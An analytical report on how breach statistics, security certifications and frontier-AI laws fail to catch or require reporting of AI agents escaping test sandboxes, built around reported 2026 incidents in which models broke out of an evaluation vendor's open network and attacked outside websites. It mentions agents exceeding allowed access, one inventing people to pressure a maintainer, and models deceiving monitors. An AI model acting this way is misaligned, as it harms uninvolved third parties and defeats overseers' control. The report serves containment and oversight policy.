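Data of this kind would capture little about the 2026 escapes. If the company that Claude Opus 4.7 broke into had reported the intrusion to one of Verizon's contributors, an analyst would probably have recorded an external attacker and the weakness in the company's website. Irregular's open connection would not appear, because the record describes what happened to the victim. Irregular would not have a record of its own either. Verizon only counts incidents that compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information asset, and by Irregular's account nobody did that to its customers' systems.

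Verizon's data end in October 2025 and Google Cloud's in December, both before the January intrusion. IBM's sample runs to February 2026, but Anthropic did not discover the intrusion until August.

Some of the reports' AI statistics cover attacks in which people directed the AI, so they don't measure how often an agent leaves its sandbox. IBM found that one in four malicious breaches were AI-enabled, by which it mostly means that criminals used deepfakes or AI-assisted malware. Verizon studied 793 attackers against whom Anthropic had taken action for misusing its models.

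The headline categories in breach data describe how attackers got in. Outgoing connections also matter, since stolen data has to leave somehow, and attackers targeted data in 73 percent of Mandiant's cloud cases. Google Cloud's advice also focuses on incoming access, recommending a policy that blocks firewall rules admitting traffic from any address. For outgoing traffic, the same recommendations include a control on data leaving through Google's own services, which would not by itself stop an agent from connecting to an outside website.

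A lab can still expect capable organisations to make configuration errors regularly. Capital One and Microsoft had large security teams, and misconfiguration remains a common way into cloud systems after years of warnings. But a lab can't use the percentages to estimate what share of its supposedly closed test environments are open, because a figure of 21 percent describes a set of successful intrusions. Estimating that share requires checking a large number of environments and counting the closed ones as well.

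The evidence on duration applies better here. Irregular's open connection lasted about as long as suppliers often take to fix faulty permissions. Most of this evidence contradicts any lab's assumption that a vendor will soon notice its own mistake.

Outbound faults could last even longer because outsiders cannot easily find them. Security researchers search the internet for open storage, and Verizon says they discover misconfigured data stores more often than anyone else. A stranger alerted Capital One, and Wiz alerted Microsoft. But no one scanning from outside can see that a test machine can open connections to the internet, unless the machine does something conspicuous. How soon a fault is found therefore depends almost entirely on whether the lab or the vendor checks from inside.

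Breach data are most useful for judging what an escaped agent would find. Attackers got in through weak or absent credentials in 27 percent of intrusions on Google's cloud. In one of Verizon's datasets, 37 percent of organisations had an administrator account without multi-factor authentication on rented cloud infrastructure. Anthropic's models relied on weaknesses of this kind, and judging by these figures, such targets are easy to find. A lab should therefore expect an open connection to be dangerous even when the model using it has no exceptional hacking skills.

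## What security certificates and cloud audits check

Most companies ask a supplier for a certificate or an auditor's report instead of inspecting its machines themselves. Most of these documents come from four general regimes: SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001, FedRAMP and the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR programme. An auditor who tried to load a web page from inside Irregular's test machines could have found the open connection months before Anthropic did. Of the four regimes, only FedRAMP's newer rules come close to requiring that test, and an assessment under those rules could easily leave out a test environment.

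A hypothetical vendor runs 200 test scenarios for several labs on machines rented from a cloud provider, and it means all 200 to be closed. For one scenario, an engineer copied the settings from an older test, so agents in it have outbound access. The vendor still holds a clean SOC 2 Type II report, although the auditor is competent and nobody lied to them.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

A SOC 2 report is an attestation, an outside auditor's signed opinion on a vendor's description of its controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria. Its *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) lets a vendor choose one or more of the five categories in the title. Common criteria, which cover areas such as access, monitoring and system changes, apply whichever categories the vendor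 chooses.

A Type I report contains the auditor's opinion on whether the vendor had suitably designed controls on a particular date. A Type II report covers a period, often six to twelve months, and adds an opinion on whether the controls worked during that time. It also describes each of the auditor's tests and its result. Type II is clearly the better choice for a lab, since a vendor can design a good control and then skip it when busy.

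The criteria are broad. Each comes with "points of focus", which are examples of what a good control might include, but neither the vendor nor the auditor has to address every one. One point of focus describes scanning for misconfigurations at regular intervals and after significant changes. Such scans would be useful in the example, but a vendor can meet the criterion in some other way. AICPA revised the points of focus in 2022 but left the criteria unchanged. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) told vendors that they might have to change their controls and disclosures as a result.

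Many of the criteria also depend on the vendor's "objectives". In a SOC 2 audit, these are largely the commitments the vendor has made to customers, usually in contracts, service agreements or public statements. If the invented vendor has never promised in writing that its tests are closed, the auditor has little to measure the open scenario against. Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about whether the connection should be open, and an audit against written commitments can't detect such a misunderstanding if the expectation was never written down.

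### How the open scenario passes

The vendor's management decides which system the audit report describes. AICPA's criteria can apply to a whole company or to a single division or function. The hypothetical vendor might reasonably choose the portal where labs exchange files and read results, because it holds customers' secrets. The report would then not cover the test machines. A lab can see this in the system description, but a busy purchasing team may look only for the auditor's opinion.

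The report probably leaves out the cloud provider as well. Under the "carve-out" method, a vendor excludes a sub-supplier's services from the audit but must state what the sub-supplier does and what types of controls it expects the sub-supplier to have, according to Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*. Under the "inclusive" method, the auditor tests both companies, but vendors do not commonly use this method, according to Lorraine's *Complementary Subservice Organization Controls*.

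Carving out the cloud provider from a vendor's audit makes sense for buildings and hardware, which the cloud's own auditors examine. Responsibility for firewall rules is less clear. Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* explains that a vendor's report must list the controls the vendor expects its customers to operate. A cloud provider would normally list firewall rules, leaving them to its customer, the evaluation vendor. The evaluation vendor might in turn expect the lab to specify what network access each test should have. The cloud provider and the vendor could both have clean reports, and the lab could have read both, without anyone having tested the connection.

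AICPA's guidance closes part of this gap. According to Moss Adams' *Demystify SOC 2* (2023), a vendor that relies on a third party for all the work under a criterion can't call that criterion inapplicable and must describe how it meets it through the third party. This should stop a vendor from ignoring network controls altogether, but it doesn't prompt anyone to consider the one bad scenario.

Suppose the test machines are in scope and the auditor examines the settings of 25 scenarios out of 200. The chance of picking the open one is then 12.5 percent. The real chance may be lower, because auditors often sample change records instead of live machines. They might check that somebody reviewed and approved each of 25 changes from the year. An engineer who copies an old scenario may not file a change record. If the engineer does file one, a colleague may have approved the new scenario in good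 faith, and the auditor would count the control as having worked.

Even if the auditor found the open scenario, the opinion might not change. An auditor decides whether the vendor has materially met a criterion, and could list one bad scenario in 200 as an exception and still give a clean opinion. Labs therefore need to read the test results at the back of a Type II report.

Timing is also a problem, because a SOC 2 report covers a period that has ended, while Irregular usually finishes a set of simulations within days. A vendor working at that speed could build, run and retire a scenario before the next audit.

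### The wording that lets it through

Like most vendor security, the SOC 2 criteria mainly address intruders. One criterion requires measures against "threats from sources outside its system boundaries", and gives the example of firewalls that protect external access points. An agent running on a test machine is already inside those boundaries, so it isn't the kind of threat this criterion describes.

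Three other criteria come closer to covering the fault. One restricts the movement and removal of information, which an auditor could interpret broadly enough to cover outgoing connections. But it is meant to prevent data leaks, and an agent can attack an outside website without taking any of the vendor's data. Another requires the vendor to detect configuration changes that introduce new vulnerabilities. In the example, the scenario was open to the internet from its first day, so there may be no later change to detect. The third requires the vendor to configure, test and approve changes to its infrastructure. This could catch the fault, but only if the vendor's tests of a new scenario include trying to reach the internet from it.

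Two additions would make the audit far more useful here. The first is a written commitment that no test machine can open a connection outside the test network without the customer's approval, which would give the auditor a standard to measure against. The second is a specific control in the vendor's description, an automated check before every run. The check tries to reach outside addresses from each test machine and blocks the run if any attempt succeeds. The auditor could then compare the full list of runs with the full list of checks instead of sampling. In the example, the check would stop the open scenario on its first run, and the auditor would confirm that nobody had been skipping the check.

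### ISO/IEC 27001 and STAR

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for an information security management system, the process an organisation uses to identify its security risks, choose controls and review whether they work. Deloitte's *Beyond defense* describes this as a continuous cycle of management, monitoring and improvement. An outside certification body audits the process in full every three years and does a smaller audit in each year between.

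The organisation defines the scope, which appears on its certificate. It also writes a statement of applicability, where it records which of the standard's 93 reference controls it uses and why it leaves out each of the others. The certificate is usually public, but a lab usually has to request the statement.

Several of the reference controls apply to the example. The organisation should set, document, monitor and review the configurations of its networks and systems, and keep development, testing and production environments separate. It should also agree security requirements with its suppliers, monitor them, and manage how it buys and uses cloud services. An auditor checking the configuration control will look for a standard configuration and evidence that the vendor reviews machines against it. A good review will find the odd scenario if the standard configuration leaves outbound access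 off, but the open scenario complies if the standard configuration doesn't mention outbound access.

Auditors for ISO certificates also work from samples, and they visit about once a year. The fault at Irregular lasted roughly half a year. If the invented vendor had a fault for six months, and an auditor inspected 25 of its 200 scenarios on one random day that year, the chance of seeing the fault would be about one in 16.

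The controls on suppliers apply to the buyer. A lab with an ISO certificate that covered its model evaluations would have to show its own auditor how it checks evaluation vendors. That requirement might have prompted someone to ask Irregular about its network, although a lab could probably satisfy the auditor by collecting the vendor's certificates.

STAR is the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry of cloud providers' security controls. At Level 1, a provider publishes its answers to a long questionnaire about its controls, and no outsider audits them. At Level 2, an outside auditor checks the provider against the Alliance's list of cloud controls, usually as an extension of a SOC 2 or ISO 27001 audit. The invented vendor could honestly answer at Level 1 that it restricts traffic between environments, because that is its policy and nobody there knows about the exception.

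Level 2's wording fits this fault better than SOC 2's. The Alliance's control on network security requires a provider to restrict connections between environments to those it has authorised, document a justification for the services and ports it allows, and review the settings at least once a year. The engineer who copied the old settings would have no justification for the open connection. But the control could reveal this only if the list of allowed connections came from the live firewall rules, because a list based on the design documents would show 200 closed scenarios.

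### FedRAMP and its automated route

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, approves cloud services for use by US government agencies. An evaluation vendor would need this approval only if it sold a cloud service to the government. FedRAMP's newest rules are still useful to a lab because they include a much better test of a closed network than the other regimes do.

FedRAMP has two routes. The older one, Rev5, relies mainly on documented plans, while 20x, which began as a pilot in 2025, relies mainly on measured outcomes (FedRAMP, 2026). In *Automating the RMF*, a field report from a pilot participant, Teuscher (2025) writes that manual assessment at a single point in time has struggled to keep pace with cloud software. The 20x route replaces it with machine-readable evidence and continuous reporting.

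The government is now committed to 20x, the newer route. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) reports that FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on June 11, 2027. But 20x has almost no track record. FedRAMP announced the first full 20x certification at Class C, the second highest of its four assurance levels, on November 2, according to its change log (2026).

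FedRAMP 20x uses short statements of the outcome a provider should achieve instead of a long catalogue of controls. One statement in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) is that the provider keeps reviewing its machines to ensure they are "appropriately configured to limit inbound and outbound network traffic". Unlike the SOC 2 criteria, this gives equal weight to outgoing and incoming traffic. FedRAMP links the statement to several controls in the government's older catalogue, including one for denying network traffic by default and allowing it only by exception.

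The rules on evidence are better still. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) separates verification, which establishes that the provider has done what it documented, from validation, which establishes that the measure works. Auditors often merge the two. In FedRAMP's example, the provider first shows that a firewall's rules exist and then shows that the firewall is blocking traffic. Outside assessors have to examine the technical measures themselves and can't rely on documents or screenshots. For the invented vendor, this would mean evidence that a test machine had tried to connect and failed.

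An assessor could still miss the open rule. The rules allow representative samples, although FedRAMP states in its guidance that it prefers measurements, such as a complete set of automated checks, where these can answer the question. Providers must review their settings "persistently", but the definition of that word permits irregular activity with gaps. According to a note to the definition, federal policies have historically misused the word "continuous" for the same thing. Providers must also look for drift, meaning changes that take a system away from its intended and assessed state. Tools for this commonly compare a machine with a stored template. If the template contains the open rule, as it would after the engineer's copying, the machine matches and the tool reports nothing.

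Scope is the larger obstacle. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to include everything likely to handle federal agencies' data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. An AI agent test environment full of fictional companies holds no such data, so the vendor can leave it out of the audit if it is properly separated from the systems that do.

Incident reporting has the same limit. The deadline for reporting some incidents is now as short as 15 minutes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, but FedRAMP requires reports only of incidents that affect, or are likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customers' data. It would probably not require a report if an agent broke into an unrelated website from a test machine.

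FedRAMP itself checks that certified providers can be reached. In July 2026 it emailed their security contacts, and 652 services responded. Ten failed the test, and FedRAMP began revoking their certification (FedRAMP, 2026). Labs could run the same test on their vendors with little effort. A vendor that doesn't read its security email can't close a connection that someone else has found. For example, Anthropic had to notify Irregular of the incidents in July.

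| Regime | Who checks | How the open scenario gets through | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | An accounting firm, over a past period | The test machines are outside the described system, or the sample misses the scenario | A written commitment to closed tests and a connection check before every run |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | A certification body, about once a year | The standard configuration doesn't mention outbound access | A standard with outbound access off, tested on live machines |
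| STAR Level 1 | The vendor | The vendor describes its policy honestly | Only the vendor's own checks |
| STAR Level 2 | An outside auditor | The vendor lists connections from its design documents | A justification for each connection in the live firewall rules |
| FedRAMP 20x | An assessor that FedRAMP recognises, at least once a year | The test machines hold no federal data | Including the test machines in the assessment |

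None of the four covers the behaviour of the agent itself, which newer audits made for AI try to address.

### Whether certified companies have fewer breaches

The evidence on whether certification prevents breaches is thin, and some of it comes from companies that sell certification. PECB, a certification body, published *No ISO 27001 Certified Companies among Largest Data Breaches 2014-2015*, which cites counts of about 24,000 certified companies in 2014. That is a tiny share of the world's companies, so a short list of the largest breaches could easily include none of them even if certification had no effect.

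Academic studies of ISO 27001 have often measured business results instead of breaches. Podrecca's thesis on the standard used an event study of 143 US-listed companies, a method that compares a company's results around an event with the results expected without it. Another study of 111 public announcements of certification found that share prices rose by a statistically significant amount. Investors evidently valued the certificate, but they may have been expecting new customers, since many buyers require one, rather than fewer intrusions.

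A survey of Israeli firms gives more direct evidence, though about security controls rather than certificates. Companies often spend on security after a breach, so a simple comparison can make well-protected firms look more prone to breaches. The researchers corrected for this statistically, using firms' answers to questions about a cybersecurity directive, and found that firms with more controls were less likely to suffer a breach. Certification therefore probably helps to the extent that it makes companies adopt controls they would otherwise have skipped, but how often it does so is unknown.

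A proper test would compare breach rates at certified and uncertified companies of similar size, in similar industries, before and after certification. It would also have to account for companies with better logs discovering more of their own breaches. Even then, like other breach data, it would provide little evidence about agents getting out.

### The Delve allegations

These checks are useful only if the auditor did the work. In March 2026, an anonymous author writing as DeepDelver accused Delve, a startup that sells compliance software, of helping hundreds of customers obtain reports with little evidence to support them. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleged that the company faked evidence, wrote the conclusions for audit firms that signed whatever they received, and told clients they were fully compliant after skipping major requirements.

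IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises the claims that matter most for a Type II report. Conclusions allegedly existed before the observation periods ended. Reports allegedly marked controls as effective despite missing evidence for access reviews, logging or incident response tests. Customers most want a SOC 2 report to confirm these basic controls.

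Delve denies this. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company says it does not conduct audits or issue reports, and describes itself as an automation platform that collects information and helps customers meet requirements. According to IANS Research, Delve also says that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the "pre-filled evidence" its accuser described was standard templates.

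The reply is partly fair, because many legitimate companies offer templates and only the auditor signs the opinion, but it does less to explain why the reports are so similar. According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, which is openly hostile to Delve, 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical and shared a typing error. Templates could explain identical descriptions of standard controls, but not identical findings if auditors had really tested several hundred different companies.

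The accusations are unproven, and much of the coverage comes from Delve's critics or other compliance companies. They have still led Y Combinator, which had invested in Delve, to part ways with it, and WeMoral reports that customers or others affected have brought a class action.

The case matters more widely because the vendor pays for its own audit. A vendor that needs a report to win a contract has good reason to prefer a fast, cheap auditor, while the customer bears much of the risk if the report is wrong. ComplianceHub.Wiki, a weak source that gives no clear basis for its figures, says that one of Delve's competitors sells SOC 2 packages for around $5,000 and that Delve's own price reportedly fell from $15,000 to $6,000. If an auditor's time costs $250 an hour, $5,000 buys 20 hours. That would allow six minutes for each of the invented vendor's 200 scenarios, with no time left for the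 rest of the audit.

A lab can protect itself from the crudest failures by checking that the auditor is a licensed firm with a real office and a record of similar work, and that the opinion is dated after the period it covers. The lab can also ask the auditor directly how it tested one or two of the controls. None of these steps requires technical expertise.

### Which certificates evaluation vendors hold

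It isn't publicly known whether Irregular held a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate when its connection was open. On its about page, the company says the world's leading AI labs trust it, but mentions neither the report nor the certificate. The omission is weak evidence that it had neither, since companies usually share SOC 2 reports only with customers who agree to keep them confidential.

Other specialised security firms do advertise ISO 27001 and SOC 2 compliance. HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, announced both in *HiddenLayer Achieves ISO 27001 and Renews SOC 2 Type 2 Compliance* (Pearcy, 2025). SpecterOps' *Trust Center* offers 2026 reports for both to people who log in. Neither firm is known to test unreleased models for the labs, but their example suggests that a company like Irregular could obtain the same documents.

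OpenAI is an example of the scope problem. It says on its trust portal for ChatGPT services that a SOC 2 Type 2 report covers its products, and it lists four ISO certificates there, including ISO 27001. But OpenAI's agents escaped from a research environment that customers don't use, and a report on products would not normally cover it. The report could therefore be accurate about ChatGPT without protecting Hugging Face.

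### What a certificate is good for

The basic controls that certificates cover would have helped in several of the incidents. The SOC 2 criteria call for giving each user no more access than necessary, and one point of focus is dividing a network into isolated parts. If auditors had examined OpenAI's research environment, they might well have questioned the login that its containers shared.

Keeping records matters even more, since Anthropic could find its incidents at Irregular only because the old transcripts still existed. SOC 2 auditors check whether a vendor monitors its systems, evaluates security events and has a procedure for telling affected parties about incidents. A vendor that doesn't do these things could let an agent escape and never work out what happened.

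The criteria also cover time pressure, which Irregular's chief executive cited. One point of focus is that management should evaluate and adjust the pressures that come with its goals. An auditor who took it seriously might have questioned whether Irregular's schedule left engineers enough time to check a network, but it is easy to pass over because it is optional.

A shared audit report also saves money, which matters at a small vendor like Irregular. If four labs each examined a vendor's access controls, logs and incident procedures, the vendor would answer much the same questions four times. One competent audit can serve all four labs and leave their own specialists free to examine the test network.

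A lab can therefore reasonably require a SOC 2 Type II report or an ISO certificate from any vendor that handles its models, provided the scope includes the machines on which agents run. Neither document is evidence that a particular test is closed, so the lab still needs to validate that before the run.

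## What AI laws and testing standards ask of labs' vendors

No general certificate obliges a vendor to keep an agent inside its test. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable models, and the European Union has a code of practice, but all four place their duties on the lab that trained the model, not on its vendors. The three state laws would probably not require even the lab to report an incident like those at Irregular.

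Suppose a lab gives an unreleased model to an evaluation vendor for a hacking test. The vendor leaves the network open, and the model breaks into a stranger's website and copies several hundred customer records. The attack injures nobody but costs the website's owner $200,000 in repairs.

### Who has duties under the state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), so it was already law when the incidents at Irregular happened. The act, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It therefore imposes no duties on an evaluation vendor, which tests models that other companies have trained, or on a company that only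 rents out machines or sells software.

Under the act, a lab does not "deploy" a model by giving it to a third party mainly for development or evaluation. This is sensible, because a lab must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, and doing so before every outside test would be impractical. The act also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from "internal use" of their models, but it does not define that term. When a vendor tests a model on its own machines, the lab could plausibly treat the test as neither deployment nor internal use.

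The duty to report incidents is wider. It covers any critical safety incident involving one of the lab's frontier models, whether or not the lab has released the model and no matter who runs the machines. A vendor's mistake could therefore require the lab to file a report, if the result were serious enough.

### Whether the attack counts as an incident

Under SB 53, stealing or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The same condition applies when a developer loses control of a model.

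Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts. The model's conduct in the example fits part of the definition of such a risk, which includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. However, the risk must be of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The website owner's loss is one five-thousandth of the $1 billion threshold. Copying records from one website is poor evidence of a risk that large, though a regulator might argue that a small attack can be the first sign of a much larger danger.

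Deception can also qualify as an incident if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count. The agent in AISI's test that invented people to pressure an outside maintainer would not meet this definition, because the maintainer was not its developer. A model that deceived only the vendor's monitors might not meet it either.

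The final text of New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) uses the same definition almost word for word, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard. This makes compliance easier for labs, but leaves the same gap in all three states.

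| Rule | In force | Who must report, and to whom | Deadline | Does the website attack count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | The lab, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | Almost certainly not |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | The lab, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Almost certainly not |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | The lab, to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | Almost certainly not |
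| EU code of practice | Final version published July 2025; voluntary | A lab that has signed, to the EU's AI Office | Depends on the harm | Unclear |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start once the lab knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Meeting the 72-hour deadline would be demanding but realistic, since Anthropic took three days to contact the affected organisations in July.

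### What a report would and would not achieve

Even if the definitions covered the attack, the lab's reporting deadlines would not start until the lab learned of it. A vendor that found the attack in its own logs and kept quiet would not break any of the three laws. Only a contract with the lab would oblige the vendor to tell the lab.

A report would not necessarily warn the vendor's other customers either. All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. Officials will prepare anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. They can pass individual reports to other parts of government, but the laws don't require them to alert other labs that use the same vendor. The exemptions also make it hard for outsiders to tell whether any lab reported a 2026 incident to California.

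Members of the public can also submit reports, so the website's owner could submit one, and presumably so could the vendor. The states must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review anyone else's. The website's owner would also have to notice the attack, which is far from certain.

California can fine a large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only each state's attorney general can seek these penalties, so the owner of the website would have to rely on other laws to recover its losses.

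New York also lets a large developer argue that another person or company was responsible for the harm. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes this as the governor's attempt to soften liability for those who report. Meta made a similar argument when it blamed Irregular for the open connection. The provision seems to concern responsibility for harm, so it should not excuse a lab that fails to report. But it lets a lab blame a vendor that has no duties under the same law.

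### How a lab's own promises could become binding

The state laws could reach a vendor's network more effectively through the safety frameworks they require large developers to publish. A framework must explain how the lab uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how it protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering. The laws don't require it to cover how the lab keeps an agent inside a vendor's test.

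A lab could add that topic to its framework itself, for example by promising that evaluation vendors will run hacking tests only on closed networks and that someone will check each network before the run. A lab that breaks its own framework violates the law, so an open connection could then lead to a fine even if the damage was far below $1 billion. This gives labs a reason to promise less, and a cautious lawyer might advise leaving out any specific commitment about a network that another company controls.

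Illinois's law, which Governor Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, was the first in any state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, an auditor must assess each large developer's internal controls every year, including the role of the senior staff responsible for how employees and contractors carry them out. An evaluation vendor is plausibly a contractor, so an auditor could ask who at the lab makes sure the vendor's tests are closed.

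The Illinois audit has better safeguards than many commercial ones because the lab can't make payment depend on the result and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Its main limit is that the auditor checks compliance only with the law's section on frameworks and transparency. If a lab's framework doesn't mention vendors' networks, the auditor has much less reason to examine them.

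The timing of the laws partly explains the gap. Governor Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Illinois's law followed less than three weeks before Anthropic began its review. The legislators who wrote the three laws were mainly concerned with catastrophes and had no public account of the incidents at Irregular.

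### The EU's code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary. Independent experts prepared it to help companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*. Companies that provide AI models sign it, so it binds vendors only indirectly.

The security measures in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice mostly concern intruders. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists preventing unauthorised network access, protecting unreleased model parameters and guarding against insiders as aims. A lab could meet all of these aims at a vendor whose test machines had open internet access.

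The code does more than the state laws to encourage outside testing. Signatories must have independent external evaluators test their models, according to the article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. A lab can claim an exemption if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. Signatories also commit to giving evaluators versions without the usual safeguards where appropriate, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The code therefore leads to more tests of the kind where a closed network matters most.

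The code is also more likely than the state laws to cover the attack on the website. It sets separate reporting deadlines for different kinds of incident, and one applies when a lab reasonably suspects that its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, which could happen without 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. But a company's website is not usually critical infrastructure, and Latham & Watkins write that the criteria for reporting serious incidents remain unclear, so a lab would have some room to argue that it didn't have to report the attack.

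### Evaluators as a possible leak

Voluntary standards matter legally because the state laws require a lab's framework to explain how it incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If these standards covered containment at vendors, a lab would find it harder to leave the subject out of its framework. But the standards written before July 2026 treated an evaluator mainly as a place where a lab's secrets could leak.

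Hurel and colleagues distinguish deliberate attacks by people, accidental compromise and misbehaviour by the model itself. They explicitly focus on the first two and consider only the part that people play. Their seven categories of risk include theft of the model, stolen credentials and accounts that stay open after a test has ended, but none covers an agent that escapes the test and attacks someone else.

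The report, published in May 2026 after workshops in late 2025, reflects the views of 39 experts. It thanks Omer Nevo of Irregular, among others. It can't fairly be faulted for missing incidents that nobody had yet disclosed, and it warns that its list of risks is incomplete. But the report shows what worried a well-informed group, with at least one member from Irregular, while the connection at Irregular was open.

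The report's matrix rates each kind of access an evaluator might have against each kind of risk. One row covers the tools and outside connections available to a model, including network access. The report rates the risk of persistent access as high for this row, because an attacker could use a backdoor through a connected tool. It gives a medium rating to the risk that outside material could contain instructions that hijack the model. The entry for "weaponisation", which the report defines as an adversary using a model to cause real harm, is "N/A".

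The paper covers misconfiguration, but as a cause of exposed information. In one example, an Anthropic contractor left a folder open to outsiders that contained guidance on which websites to use in training the company's models. There was no evidence that anyone had misused it. The contractor's mistake resembled Irregular's, except that it exposed information rather than letting a model out.

Their recommendations would still have helped. They include assessing an evaluator's security before granting access and agreeing in advance how each side will report incidents to the other. However, they make the developer alone responsible for every technical control they list. This suits a test on the lab's own systems, but in the Irregular case the vendor controlled the network.

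The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) comes closer in one passage. It asks outside assessors for "sufficient security guarantees", particularly when a developer provides a model with fewer safeguards than the released version. A lab could read these guarantees as including a closed network. But the report doesn't explain what they should cover, and its general security principle is about sensitive information. It also presents itself as a description of members' practices, not a set of requirements.

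### Access levels and assurance levels

Researchers have proposed two easily confused scales: access levels, which describe how much of a model an evaluator can see or change, and assurance levels, which describe how much confidence an audit of a lab deserves.

Hurel and colleagues adopt the access scale from a paper by Charnock and colleagues. At AL1, the evaluator can send prompts and see the answers, but learns little about how the model works. At AL2, the evaluator gets partial access to the model's internals and may be able to retrain the model on new data. At AL3, the evaluator has full access to the weights, the training data and detailed documentation.

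The scale ranks the danger to the lab's secrets well, but it could mislead a lab about the danger to people and companies uninvolved in the test. In a basic hacking test, the vendor only needs to send the model prompts and run the commands it returns. That requires little more than AL1, but if the network is open, the test can end in an attack on a real company. A researcher who studies the weights at AL3 without letting the model run commands could steal something very valuable, but could not accidentally let an agent escape. A lab that saves its strictest checks for AL3 would therefore pay the least attention to the kind of test that went wrong at Irregular. It needs to assess separately what the model can do and reach during the test.

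*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI. AAL-2, the near-term goal for the most advanced companies, gives auditors more confidential information and relies less on what the company tells them. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

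This proposal deals with agents more directly than the other standards from before July 2026. It covers harm to third parties from a system that pursues the wrong goal, and it emphasizes that a model can cause harm before it is publicly deployed. It also calls for automated monitoring to detect changes to a company's configurations. Its discussion of the auditors' own access, however, is again mainly about protecting the lab's information.

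An AAL-1 audit of Anthropic would probably not have found the open connection, because Anthropic believed the network was closed and would have told the auditor so. At AAL-2, an auditor might have asked for evidence from the vendor, but only if the audit extended to tests outside the lab. The top levels mainly add protection against a company that lies, which would not have helped with a mistake neither company knew about.

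### Guidance since the incidents

Official guidance has begun to address the environment agents run in. In November 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate warned against relying solely on prompts or built-in safeguards. This is good advice for vendors as well as labs, but it is only guidance, so ignoring it carries no penalty, and a vendor outside Australia may never read it.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is well placed to write a more detailed standard. Hurel and colleagues report that it has tested models before release and has voluntary testing agreements with leading developers, although the government refocused the center on national security in 2025. Federal guidance could also gain legal force, because each of the three states lets a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal guidance document that the state has approved,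 provided the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. A federal definition of an incident that included attacks on outsiders during tests would therefore apply without new state laws, but only to labs that chose to follow it.

### Whether evaluators need binding rules

The main argument for regulating evaluators directly is that the people their tests put at risk have no say in how evaluators work. A lab can write security terms into its contract or switch vendors, but the owner of a random website can do neither and may not learn that a test took place. Commercial pressure is a weak substitute for regulation, as Irregular's case showed. Rules that apply only to labs depend on a lab knowing what its vendor has done, and in that case the lab did not know for months.

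Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for AI auditors, with real consequences for poor work. An "auditor of auditors", similar to the US board that oversees listed companies' auditors, would have the power to revoke accreditation. Their proposal concerns firms that audit labs, but a similar body could also set containment rules for firms that run hacking tests.

Opponents of accreditation can reply that there are too few evaluators already. The Frontier Model Forum writes that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. If accreditation took two employees' full time, that would be 4 percent of the staff at a firm of Irregular's size, but 40 percent of a five-person research group. The small group might stop testing. That would leave larger firms that depend more on the labs for income, which could make testing less independent as well as rarer.

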